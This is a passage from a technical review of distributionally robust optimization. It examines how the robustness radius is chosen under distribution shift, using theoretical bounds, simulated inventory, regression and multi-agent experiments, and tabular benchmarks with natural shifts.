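The table compares ε = 0 with ε = 0.4 under the source distribution and three target distributions, each at a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 from the source.

| Mean of the distribution in use | Expected cost at ε = 0 | Expected cost at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| μ (no shift) | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| 0.6μ | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| 1.4μ | −0.90 | −0.66 |
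| μ plus 0.4 at right angles to it | −0.50 | −0.42 |

On source data, ε = 0.4 costs 0.08 more than ε = 0, so an analyst who validates on the source will reject ε = 0.4. The difference in cost on one held-out observation has a standard deviation of 0.4, so 0.08 is two standard errors with 100 held-out observations and twenty with 10,000. More data therefore make the analyst more certain that zero is the best radius for the source, whatever the target is.

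If the target mean is 0.6μ, rejecting ε = 0.4 was a mistake, because it performs better than ε = 0 by 0.08. If the target mean is 1.4μ, ε = 0.4 performs worse than ε = 0 by 0.24. Robustness helps in the first case because the returns on the investor's positions fall, which is exactly the worst case that DRO considers. In the second case those returns rise, and the robust investor's positions are too small.

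Subtracting the cost at ε = 0 from the cost at ε gives a general condition:

$$\varepsilon\left(\mu\cdot\nu-1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

A positive radius lowers the cost only if μ·ν falls below 1 by more than ε/2. For ε = 0.4, the target mean must move more than 0.2 in the direction of −μ. If a shift of length 0.4 is equally likely to go in any direction, this happens only about 6% of the time, because most directions in ten dimensions are nearly at right angles to μ. Averaged over all directions, the cost is 0.08 higher at ε = 0.4 than at ε = 0, the same increase as on the source.

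The robust decision guarantees a cost of at most −0.18 under every target within a distance of 0.4, while the cost of the SAA decision can be as high as −0.10. A decision-maker who cannot tolerate a high cost may therefore prefer ε = 0.4. One who wants to stay close to the best decision for the target may prefer SAA (ε = 0), because its cost is only 0.08 above the best achievable if the target's mean is 0.6μ or 1.4μ. With ε = 0.4, the excess is zero at 0.6μ and 0.32 at 1.4μ.

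Under a target with mean ν, a decision x has excess cost ½|x − ν|². Since μ is midway between the two target means, no decision can have an excess cost below 0.08 under both targets. This limit applies to every method and sample size, unless the analyst has information about which target to expect.

### Upper bounds on the cost under the target

Li and colleagues prove bounds that include the target explicitly. They consider the excess cost of a decision under P′, which is its expected cost minus J′, the lowest expected cost that any decision could achieve there. Let J be the corresponding minimum under P, and x* the decision that attains it. They assume that outcomes and costs are bounded and that no decision's cost changes by more than κ̄ per unit of distance. For SAA, with high probability,

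$$\text{excess cost}\ \le\ \bar\kappa\,W(P,P')+(J-J')+\text{sampling error}.$$

The first term limits how much more the SAA decision can cost under the target than under the source. The second compares the best achievable costs in the two environments. It does not depend on the method and can be negative. For DRO with radius ε, the bound is

$$\text{excess cost}\ \le\ \bar\kappa\,\max\{0,\,W(P,P')-\varepsilon\}+\Lambda_\varepsilon+(J-J')+\text{sampling error}.$$

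In the first term, Li and colleagues use the distance from P′ to the nearest distribution in a ball of radius ε around P. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, this is the amount by which the shift exceeds the radius. It falls as ε grows and reaches zero once the ball contains P′. The new term, Λ_ε, is the difference between the worst-case cost of x* over that ball and its cost under P. It rises with ε, so guarding against larger shifts increases this term.

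The proof has three steps:

1. The cost of DRO's decision under P′ exceeds its worst-case cost over the ball by at most κ̄ times the remaining distance.
2. Because DRO minimizes the worst-case cost, its decision has a worst-case cost no higher than that of x*, apart from sampling error.
3. The worst-case cost of x* is J + Λ_ε, and subtracting J′ gives the bound.

As in other theorems that don't require coverage, the sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/2) in any fixed dimension, but the constants are large. One term in the error bound is 72κ̄D/√N, where D is the greatest distance between two outcomes. If κ̄D = 1, no decision's cost can vary by more than 1, but this term alone exceeds 1 until N reaches 5,184.

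Li and colleagues present their theorem as the first to make the trade-off in the DRO radius explicit for a given target. If the regularization formula holds, Λ_ε equals εκ(x*), where κ(x*) is the steepness of the cost of x*. Each unit of radius then lowers the bound by κ̄ − κ(x*), until ε reaches W(P, P′). In the ten-dimensional example with decisions of length up to 2, κ̄ is 2 and κ(x*) is 1. For a shift of 0.4, the part of the bound that depends on the method is 0.8 for SAA and 0.4 for DRO with ε = 0.4.

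These numbers are the same for target means of 0.6μ and 1.4μ, although SAA has the lower cost in the second case. A lower upper bound does not imply a lower cost. Li and colleagues' illustration has the same limitation. Its source always produces the value 1, and a decision x between 0 and 1 has cost |1 − xξ|. SAA and DRO with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, so their costs are the same under every target. The SAA bound is exact, and the DRO bound is never lower.

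The theorem cannot establish an advantage for DRO over SAA when data are plentiful, as the following argument, original to this text, shows. With that much data, SAA chooses x*. Let Δ be the increase in the cost of x* when P′ replaces P, so that the excess cost of SAA is Δ + J − J′. If ε is smaller than the shift, the ball around P contains a mixture of P and P′ in which P′ has weight ε/W(P, P′). Under that mixture the cost of x* rises by the same fraction of Δ, so Λ_ε is at least as large as this rise. The remaining-distance term is at least the rest of Δ, because the cost rises by at most κ̄ per unit of distance. If ε is larger, the ball contains P′ itself, so Λ_ε alone is at least Δ. The SAA decision therefore satisfies the DRO bound at every radius.

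The bound also does not supply a usable radius. When κ̄ exceeds κ(x*), the bound is lowest at ε = W(P, P′), which the analyst cannot estimate from source data. Li and colleagues calibrate the radius only where they assume partial knowledge of the shift, such as its magnitude or direction, because they find no principled way to choose it from training data alone. They also warn against choosing a large radius just to cover the target, since real shifts often do not follow the worst-case direction.

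The missing information can take several forms. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets the radius from estimated probabilities of shifts in individual features, which can come from historical data or expert judgement. Sutter and colleagues use partial knowledge of the target, such as the average age in the population, to move the centre of the ball, so the radius has to cover only sampling error.

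The same problem arises when another parameter replaces the radius. Robust satisficing, a related method, allows a sample cost somewhat above the minimum and selects the decision whose expected cost rises most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, gave guarantees for this method under shift and found it less sensitive to tuning than DRO. The 2026 paper improves the earlier bound by removing its dependence on the slow Wasserstein rate. The user must still decide how much extra cost to allow, and the value that minimizes the new bound depends on the unknown distance W(P, P′).

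### When source performance predicts target performance

A defender of cross-validation can reply that the two-target argument covers every conceivable shift, while real shifts are more limited. If decisions that do well on held-out source data usually do well under the target too, cross-validation may select a good radius without any information about the shift. Whether they usually do is an empirical question about which pairs of source and target occur, and the two-target argument does not refute the defender's answer.

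The claim is true in some cases. Expected cost is linear in the distribution, so if a firm uses its decision under many target distributions whose average is the source distribution, its average cost across the targets equals the source cost. The radius with the lowest source cost then also has the lowest average cost across the targets. In the ten-dimensional example, the shifts in the mean only need to cancel out. Cross-validation is harder to justify when shifts tend to go in the same direction, for example if the opportunities in past data usually shrink once investors begin to exploit them.

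Evidence for choosing the radius by cross-validation must come from comparing different radii on the same problem. A high correlation between source and target performance across unrelated models is not enough, because a poor model may do badly everywhere. Even a high correlation across radii can be misleading. In the example with a target mean of 0.6μ, the source and target costs of the eleven radii 0, 0.1, …, 1 have a correlation of 0.78, yet the radius with the lowest source cost is zero, which does no better under the target than ε = 0.8. The correlation is high because both costs rise once ε exceeds 0.4. Below 0.4, where the cross-validated radius lies, source cost rises with ε while target cost falls. A more relevant measure is the difference in target cost between the radius that source validation selects and the best radius for the target.

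The evidence would also have to come from shifts similar to the one the decision-maker expects, and it would support only the decision, not the certificate. If a shift raises the cost of every decision by 0.2, source validation still ranks all the radii correctly, but a certificate that exceeds the source cost by less than 0.2 is no longer valid.

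## Experiments in which the shift is imposed

In a simulation, researchers can choose the target distribution as well as the source, so they can compare radii under shifts of any size. The experiments below do this for inventory planning, regression and multi-agent learning.

### Two products with limited capacity

Li and colleagues consider a newsvendor who stocks two products. Under the source distribution, demand for each is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The two orders together cannot exceed 105. The target distribution has different means but the same covariance.

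Li and colleagues restrict the ball to normal distributions with the source covariance and a mean within ε of the estimated mean, because an ordinary Wasserstein ball would leave the newsvendor's order unchanged. They compare DRO with SAA and with robust satisficing, and derive the cost target for robust satisficing from the same information about the shift.

Li and colleagues first assume that the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. They set ε to the true size and draw 500 random directions. As the shift grows, DRO tends to improve relative to SAA, but not for every direction. Robustness moves stock towards product 2, whose shortages cost more, and this is a mistake if demand rises mainly for product 1. Robust satisficing does worse than SAA overall, and the gap widens as the shift grows.

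In the second experiment, the analyst knows the direction of the shift but not its size. The true shift is 16, or eight standard deviations of demand, and the assumed shift ranges from a third of the true shift to four times the true shift. Li and colleagues draw 50 directions in which demand rises mainly for product 1 and 50 in which it rises mainly for product 2.

When product 2's demand rises and the assumed shift is much too small, DRO and robust satisficing can both improve on SAA, and robust satisficing can beat DRO. When the assumed shift is too large, DRO does better than robust satisficing, although its cost eventually rises again. When product 1's demand rises, DRO with a small radius stays close to SAA and sometimes improves on it slightly. Both methods do worse as the assumed shift grows, and robust satisficing worsens faster than DRO.

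Li and colleagues plot these results as cost differences. The following calculation is original to this text and uses their parameters to approximate costs. It assumes that the analyst knows the source mean exactly and that only one product's demand shifts.

| Radius | Order of product 1 | Order of product 2 | Cost under the source | Cost if product 1's demand rises by 16 | Cost if product 2's demand rises by 16 |
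|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAA) | 51.3 | 51.9 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 72.9 |
| 5.3 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 45.8 | 67.0 |
| 10.7 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 59.2 |
| 16 | 47.9 | 57.1 | 14.1 | 61.5 | 51.4 |
| 32 | 40.8 | 64.2 | 41.9 | 89.9 | 37.8 |
| 48 | 33.7 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 118.4 | 54.4 |
| 64 | 26.5 | 78.5 | 98.9 | 146.9 | 82.9 |

SAA leaves 1.7 units of capacity unused. With a small radius, the robust solution uses them to order more of both products, which helps if demand for either one rises. Once capacity is full, every extra unit of product 2 replaces a unit of product 1.

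When product 2's demand rises by 16, the best radius is about 34, more than twice the size of the shift. DRO must also guard against higher demand for product 1, so at large radii it moves only 0.44 units of stock per unit of radius. Setting ε to 16, the size of the shift, therefore gives a cost of 51.4, compared with 37.4 at the best radius. When product 1's demand rises instead, ε = 16 gives a cost 14.5 higher than SAA does.

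The same calculation helps interpret the experiment with random directions. For a shift of 16 and a matching radius, DRO has a lower cost than SAA in only 7 of 16 equally spaced directions, but it saves about 4 on average because the savings are larger than the losses.

### Stores that can share stock

In a second application, Li and colleagues model ten stores that order stock before seeing demand. Once demand is known, the stores can ship stock to each other or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store has mean 20 and variance 50. Each store can order up to 40 units in advance, at a unit cost of 5, 10 or 20.

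The target means lie at a distance of 4 from the source means, in a random direction that lowers no store's mean demand. Total demand therefore rises from 200 by between 4 and 12.6 units, a much milder shift than in the newsvendor problem. The analyst again knows the direction of the shift but has to assume its size. Li and colleagues evaluate each decision on 1,000 draws from the target.

When the assumed shift is too small, the robust methods generally cost less than SAA, which orders too little for the higher demand. Robust satisficing has the lowest cost when the assumed shift is far too small. When the assumed shift is too large and ordering in advance costs 5 per unit, DRO does substantially worse than both SAA and robust satisficing. This disadvantage shrinks as the ordering cost rises, and DRO can eventually do better than robust satisficing, which by then may cost more than SAA.

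Li and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting total cost into advance orders and later operations. At a unit cost of 5, DRO's spending on advance orders quickly levels off while its later costs fall almost to zero. A larger radius then adds stock that saves very little. At a unit cost of 20, DRO's orders increase more gradually.

A simplified version with one store suggests why the ordering cost matters so much. If demand cannot exceed 40, the procurement formula of Zhou and colleagues implies that DRO switches from the SAA order to the maximum order at a radius of about 1.6 when a unit costs 5, 4.1 when it costs 10, and 10.8 when it costs 20. When stock is cheap, the maximum order is worthwhile as protection against even a small worst-case shift. The real problem has ten stores and allows shipments between them, so these thresholds illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the results.

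For most assumed shifts, robust satisficing also has a lower 95th percentile of total cost than DRO, even where DRO's mean cost is competitive.

### Regression with shrinking coefficients

In their 2024 paper on robust satisficing, Li and colleagues impose a shift on a linear regression with two predictors. The source coefficients are 2 and −1. For the target, they shrink both coefficients towards zero by the same factor below 1 and leave the distribution of the predictors unchanged. The models minimize absolute error, and they are scored by mean squared error on the target.

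When the coefficients shrink by less than 5%, robust satisficing performs about as well as SAA, or slightly worse at its more robust settings. When they shrink by more than 12.5%, it almost always performs better.

For a shrinkage of 10%, Li and colleagues also vary the radius of DRO. The best radius is about 0.215, and DRO improves on SAA only when the radius is below 0.24. The squared error of DRO can reach 0.30 when the radius is within 15% of its best value, while the error of robust satisficing is 0.125 within 15% of its best setting. They conclude that robust satisficing needs less precise tuning than DRO.

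Overshooting the best radius by 15% can raise the error above SAA's by more than five times the most that any radius could lower it. With ample data, SAA recovers the source coefficients, and its squared error on the target exceeds the unavoidable noise by only 0.0275, so no radius can improve on SAA by more than that. The noise is at most 0.125, the error that robust satisficing achieves, so the error of 0.30 after overshooting is at least 0.147 higher than SAA's.

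The comparison with robust satisficing is less clear. Li and colleagues show that, in this problem, every setting of robust satisficing gives the same solution as some DRO radius. Both methods therefore choose from the same set of coefficient vectors, and their lowest errors are comparable. They differ in how much a given percentage change in the setting moves the coefficients. Applying a 15% error to both settings is a fair test only if analysts misjudge the two by the same proportion. If an analyst instead specified the DRO solution by the increase in sample loss it allows, DRO would be no more sensitive than robust satisficing.

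### A game with a trap

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, impose a shift on a game for four learning agents. Each agent chooses a safe or a risky action. If a fraction q of them choose the risky one, the group falls into a trap with probability

$$(0.6+\sigma)\,q,$$

where σ is the size of the shift. If the group avoids the trap, its reward tends to be higher when more agents took the risk. Training uses a ball based on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The agents train with σ = 0 and then play under a shift without further learning.

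Ghosh and colleagues train with six radii and test each policy with no shift and with a shift of 0.4. The table gives average returns (higher is better) and their reported spread.

| Training radius | Return without shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
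| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

Robustness lowers the average result by about 0.03 without the shift and raises it by more than 0.2 with it. But these averages come from only three random seeds, with 50 test episodes each. If the table reports standard deviations across seeds, as the paper's charts do, the increase from 0.037 to 0.214 is only about 1.6 standard errors. If the spread is across all 150 episodes, the increase is about 11. Ghosh and colleagues warn against ranking the radii above 0.2.

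A separate experiment with 200 episodes per seed supports the general pattern. Without a shift, the average return is 0.392 for a radius of zero and 0.338 for a radius of 0.3. The two returns are equal at a shift of about 0.1, and at a shift of 0.4 they are 0.063 and 0.277. This experiment still used only three seeds, but it also tested intermediate shifts, and the returns change in a consistent direction.

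The structure of the game explains much of the result. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and average q when the group avoids the trap, the expected return is

$$q\,\big[1-(0.6+\sigma)\,q\big].$$

If all four agents take the risk, the return falls from 0.40 without a shift to zero at σ = 0.4, where the trap is certain. If two take it, the return falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The reported returns are close to these values, which suggests that nearly all the agents take the risk when trained without robustness and about half do when trained at the larger radii.

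The formula may also explain why returns level off above a radius of 0.2. Four agents can produce only five values of q, and two risky agents are the best choice for every shift from 0.2 to about 0.73. Training at 0.2 and at 0.5 can therefore produce the same behaviour. In a problem with continuous decisions, such as the newsvendor's, increasing the radius would keep changing the decision even after the radius was too large.

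### How the best radius changes with the shift

In both the game and the regression, no robustness is best for small shifts and some robustness is best for larger ones. In the newsvendor problem, the best radius is about 17 when demand for product 2 rises by 8, and about 34 when it rises by 16. When demand for product 1 rises, however, the best radius is about 5 or less for both sizes of shift. The best radius grows with the shift only when robustness changes the decision in the way the shift requires.

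None of these experiments selects a radius by cross-validation, but their results under the source distribution indicate what it would select. In the newsvendor problem, the source cost is lowest at a radius of zero, so with ample data cross-validation would choose a radius near zero. The newsvendor would then pay 72.9 when product 2's demand rises by 16, nearly twice the cost at the best radius. In the regression, cross-validation would choose a radius near zero instead of 0.215. In the game, the average return without a shift is also highest at a radius of zero, where the return under the shift is 0.037 instead of about 0.26.

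In small samples, cross-validation may select a positive radius to reduce sampling error, and that radius may happen to protect against a shift as well. As data accumulate, the selected radius shrinks, as it did in the portfolio study of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and the protection weakens.

### Whether too small or too large a radius costs more

Too small a radius does more harm in some experiments, and too large a radius does more in others. In the game, a radius of zero loses more than 0.2 at a shift of 0.4, while a radius of 0.5 loses almost nothing. In the regression, a radius 15% too large can perform far worse than no robustness. In the store network, an excessive radius also hurts performance when stock is cheap, but less so when stock is expensive.

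In the newsvendor problem, the effect of the radius depends on which product's demand rises. If product 2's demand rises by 16, SAA costs 35 more than the best radius, and a radius of 64 costs 45 more. If product 1's demand rises, SAA costs slightly more than the best radius, but a radius of 64 costs about 100 more.

A radius that is much too small gives a decision close to SAA's, and one that is much too large gives a decision close to the most cautious one available. Which error is worse depends on which of these two decisions performs worse under the target. In the game, at a shift of 0.4, the policy in which all four agents take the risk earns nothing, while the cautious policy still earns about 0.26. In the store network, SAA stocks only slightly too little, while filling the warehouses is wasteful. Before choosing a radius, an analyst can compare the two extreme decisions under a few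 plausible targets, which requires some idea of the targets but not a precise estimate of the shift.

### Shifts that the ball does not contain

A ball can lead to a better decision even if it does not contain the target. In the main regression experiment, the distance allows changes to the predictors but not to the response. The target changes the distribution of the response, so it is infinitely far from the source and no ball of finite radius contains it. DRO still helps because it shrinks the coefficients, and the shift shrinks them too.

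If the coefficients instead grew by 10%, to 2.2 and −1.1, the same robust solution would do worse than SAA. Suppose DRO chooses 1.8 and −0.9, the ideal values for the shrunken target. Its squared error then exceeds the noise by 0.11, four times the excess for SAA.

The newsvendor's ball contains only distributions with the source covariance, so it cannot represent greater variability. If the standard deviation of demand doubles to 4 while the means stay the same, a radius of 5.3 still lowers the expected cost from 12.2 to 11.3, because more variable demand also calls for larger orders.

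Conversely, a ball that contains the target can lead to a worse decision than SAA. At ε = 16, the newsvendor's ball contains the target in which product 1's demand rises by 16, but under that target the robust order costs 61.5 and SAA's order costs 47.0. Containment does provide a valid certificate. The worst-case cost at this radius is 64.1, which is above the robust order's cost under either shift. SAA's estimate of 5.5 is far below the cost of its order under both.

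### What a chosen shift cannot show

The shifts in these experiments gave the methods being tested a good chance of working. In the 2024 regression, Li and colleagues considered smoother coefficients rather than arbitrary changes, because DRO and robust satisficing typically produce smoother coefficients than SAA. In the 2026 newsvendor experiment with a known direction and in the store network, demand always rises and shortages are the main concern. In the game, the shift always makes the trap more likely, and its size is measured in the same units as the training radius.

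Such choices are reasonable for testing whether a mechanism works. The newsvendor experiments are the most informative because they include shifts in directions where robustness does harm. But they do not measure how often such shifts occur in practice, and the best radius depends on that frequency. If a demand rise of 16 is equally likely for either product, the best radius in the table is 10.7, with an average cost of 55.6, compared with 59.9 for SAA. If the rise is three times as likely to affect product 1 as product 2, the best radius is 5.3.

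The experiments also don't test how the selection rules compare in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* compares the cross-validated radius with the best one, but only on test data from the source distribution. Repeating that design with test data shifted by several amounts and in several directions would measure how much an analyst loses by tuning on source data, though researchers would still have to choose which shifts to include.

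## Evidence from datasets with naturally occurring shift

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the shift. To study shifts that occur naturally, they can train a model on data from one place or period and test it on data from another. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, 2026) does this for 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, across 8 tabular datasets and 172 source-target pairs. In these tests, the robust methods perform no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and how its settings are tuned matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

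The dispute over the radius may still matter despite this result. A radius can have little effect on average because it helps under some shifts and hurts under others, or because the ball has the wrong shape at every size. An earlier version of the study gives enough detail to examine both possibilities.

### Census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses five datasets. Three come from a US census survey and are used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a traffic accident is severe and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. Most of the target populations are other states or cities, so a classifier trained in California might have to predict incomes in Puerto Rico. One setting compares different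 years in New York, and another artificially changes the proportions of younger and older people within California.

Five of the 22 methods were forms of DRO. CVaR-DRO takes the worst case over all reweightings of the data that multiply no observation's weight by more than a fixed factor, and χ²-DRO takes it over reweightings within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the data. Two others are variants of these that are less sensitive to outliers. Group DRO takes the worst case over predefined groups, such as men and women. For each pair of source and target, Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method, varying the settings of the underlying model together with those of DRO. They kept the configuration that performed best on validation data from the source.

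DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined most closely and underperformed in the other four. Ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, were competitive in six. The comparison puts DRO at a disadvantage because every DRO method used a neural network, which may account for part of the difference. The trees were no more robust, since they lost at least as much accuracy between source and target. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees may have fitted the source better.

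To find out why accuracy fell, Liu and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It separates a change in the inputs X from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The relation can only be compared for inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the source P and the target P′. With L for the loss, the increase from source to target is the sum of three differences:

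$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_P[L|X]-\mathbb{E}_P[L]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L|X]-\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_P[L|X]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L]-\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L|X]\big).$$

The middle difference keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the relation. The other two keep the relation fixed and change the inputs.

Suppose young people make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. A classifier is wrong for 10% of young people in both places, and for 20% of older people in the source but 30% in the target. Its error rate rises from 12% to 26%. On the shared distribution, which is half young and half old, its error rate is 15% under the source relation and 20% under the target relation. The 14-point rise consists of 3 points from source to shared, 5 from the changed relation, and 6 from shared to target.

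In the real data, accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs, and in 87% of these a change in the relation between the features and the outcome accounted for more than half of the fall. Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation changed because of missing variables, such as local economic conditions that affect income but are not in the data.

### How well source accuracy predicts target accuracy

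Liu and colleagues plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for every configuration of all 22 methods and fitted a straight line. The line's R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains.

A rough calculation, original to this text, converts R² into a measure of how well source validation works. If source and target accuracy are jointly normal and positively correlated across configurations, choosing the configuration with the highest source accuracy achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the improvement over a typical configuration that choosing by target accuracy would achieve.

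| Source and target | Fall in accuracy (XGBoost) | Part due to changed relation | R² | Share of possible improvement, √R² | DRO competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 | 44% | no |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 | 61% | yes |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 | 71% | yes |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 | 62% | no |
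| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 | 19% | no |
| Health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 | 87% | no |
| Income in California, younger to older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 | 92% | yes |

Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well in the last two settings, where mainly the inputs change, and much less well in the others. The percentages may still overstate how well source validation works, because configurations that do badly everywhere raise R². The calculation also covers every configuration of every method, so it does not isolate the effect of the radius.

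The table shows no simple rule for when to use DRO. DRO was competitive both where only the inputs changed and where only the relation between inputs and outcome changed, and neither the size nor the cause of the drop in performance distinguishes its successes from its failures.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy across 15 tasks. Liu and colleagues dispute that the trend holds in general. Both findings can be right if the datasets differ in their kind of shift, but an analyst would then need to know which kind is present before relying on source validation.

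### Validation on the source and on the target

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared validation on the training domains, on a domain left out of training, and on the test domain. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new domains. The same year, Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts, and compared in-distribution validation data with shifted validation data. For ordinary training, the shifted data gave similar or only slightly better results.

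The WILDS result counts against the strongest form of the worry about cross-validation. Source data were often enough to choose a good setting for the shifts in that benchmark, even though they cannot show which setting is best for every conceivable target. The result is less reassuring for DRO. A bad choice of ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate or stopping time, tends to hurt performance everywhere, including on source data. For a DRO radius, source validation measures the loss in source performance but not the protection against shift.

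Liu and colleagues tested this for California and Puerto Rico. They selected configurations by four criteria:

- highest average accuracy on validation data from California
- smallest difference in accuracy between subgroups in California
- highest accuracy for the worst subgroup in California
- highest average accuracy on validation data from Puerto Rico

The three selection criteria that used Californian data gave similar results, but selecting on data from Puerto Rico, the target, improved DRO substantially. Focusing on the worst subgroup in the source therefore did not work as well as using target data, even though it resembles the worst-case reasoning behind DRO.

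Tree ensembles have no radius, yet they also improved substantially when tuned on the target, so at least part of the benefit of target data does not come from choosing a radius. Even for DRO, tuning changed the neural network's settings as well as the radius. On the other hand, methods for imbalanced data were also sensitive to their configuration but improved little, so sensitivity alone does not explain the improvement in DRO. A clearer test would fix the network and choose only the radius, once on the source and once on the target. The difference in target accuracy would measure how much accuracy is lost by cross-validating the radius on the source.

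### The radius that Puerto Rico would require

In the benchmark, the size of each ambiguity set was chosen by validation rather than from a theorem. The next calculation, also original to this report, estimates what a theoretical radius would have provided.

Liu and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier on 20,000 Californian records. Its error rate was 18.3% in California and 28.6% in Puerto Rico. For a classifier fixed in advance, the earlier formula z²/(2N) gives a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.00007 for 95% reliability. The worst-case error rate over all reweightings of the observed records within this radius is about 18.8%, almost ten points below the rate in Puerto Rico.

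The radius needed for a valid certificate in Puerto Rico is easy to calculate. The reweighting with the smallest divergence that raises an error rate from e to e′ multiplies the weight of every error by the same factor. Its divergence is

$$e'\log\frac{e'}{e}+(1-e')\log\frac{1-e'}{1-e}.$$

With e = 0.183 and e′ = 0.286, this is 0.031, more than 450 times the theoretical radius. Using the profile radius for a model with ten parameters would reduce the ratio to about 70. Collecting more Californian records would increase the ratio again, because only the theoretical radius would shrink.

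Even the larger radius would fix only the certificate and would not change which classifier is chosen. In a ball of reweighted data, the worst case for the error rate puts more weight on the records that the classifier gets wrong. For a given radius, the worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate, and rises with it until the worst case reaches 100%. The classifier with the fewest errors on the source thus has the lowest worst-case error rate at every radius, much as every radius gives the same order quantity in that version of the newsvendor problem.

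In practice, the radius does affect the classifier, because training minimizes a smooth loss such as the logarithmic loss instead of the error rate. A larger radius gives more weight to records with high losses. But the worst-case argument for this weighting applies to the smooth loss, while the benchmark measures accuracy. This mismatch may be one reason CVaR-DRO and χ²-DRO, which both reweight the data, show no consistent advantage.

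### The effect of the model and the effect of the set

In the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Hongseok Namkoong, a co-author of both versions of the benchmark, reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that relates target performance to the type of model, the distance that defines the ambiguity set, the radius, the kind of shift and the validation criterion. The type of model has the largest effect, and using trees matters far more than any feature of the ambiguity set. The effect of the ambiguity set differs between predicting income and predicting health insurance, and DRO is unreliable even when the score is the accuracy in the worst state.

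The radius can matter for individual targets even when its average effect is zero. For example, a larger radius might raise accuracy by 3 points for half of the targets and lower it by 3 points for the rest. An analyst who knew the target would then care a great deal about the radius. Comparisons between the radius and other settings also depend on the range tested for each. If all the radii are close to zero, the choice among them will appear unimportant next to the choice between a linear model and an ensemble of trees.

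Tree-based models do not always do better, either. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports scores for the worst-off group on five tabular datasets. XGBoost has a higher worst-group score than an ordinary neural network on four of them, by 3.8 points on average. On the fifth, Bank, XGBoost scores 33.9 and the neural network 42.0. TabICL, a model pretrained for tabular data, has a higher average worst-group score over the five datasets (47.5) than XGBoost (46.0) or the neural network (44.7), but it also scores lower than the neural network on Bank. Changing the model can therefore also make results worse on some targets, although it improves them on most of these datasets.

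### A wrong radius, a wrong set or missing information

DRO may perform poorly on real data because the radius is wrong for an otherwise suitable ambiguity set, because the set has the wrong shape, or because the source data lack information that no set can replace. Each problem needs a different remedy.

If the radius is the problem, the same method with a different radius should do well on the target. DRO improved after tuning on data from Puerto Rico, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because the tuning also changed other settings.

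If the shape of the uncertainty set is the problem, changing the radius will help little, while a different set may help a lot. Namkoong tested the shape by examining the worst-case distribution that DRO constructs during training. If that distribution resembled real targets, a model trained directly on it should do well on them. He trained two kinds of tree ensemble on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball. Their lowest accuracy over 50 target states improved, but their overall accuracy across the states fell a lot, so training on the worst-case distribution prepared them poorly for most states.

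In another experiment, Namkoong changed the set directly by using forms of DRO that allow only selected variables to shift. The task was predicting health insurance, where the relation between income and insurance changes most between Nebraska and Louisiana. Performance varied a lot depending on which variables were selected. The same happened in a task where the source contained people under 25 and the target contained older people. These results support the claim that the set's shape matters, but ranking the variables by how much they shift requires data from the target.

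*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also compares sets of different shapes, using an imposed shift in an older census dataset called Adult. The training data contain every level of education equally often, while the test data keep the original proportions. Ordinary training has an average accuracy of 0.55 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.08. Standard DRO also does very poorly, while a method that allows for uncertainty within each group does better. This improvement is hard to interpret because the baselines are so weak. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the $50,000 threshold, so if the average is over individuals, predicting a low income for everyone would be much more accurate than 0.55. The better result may therefore reflect more successful training as well as a better set.

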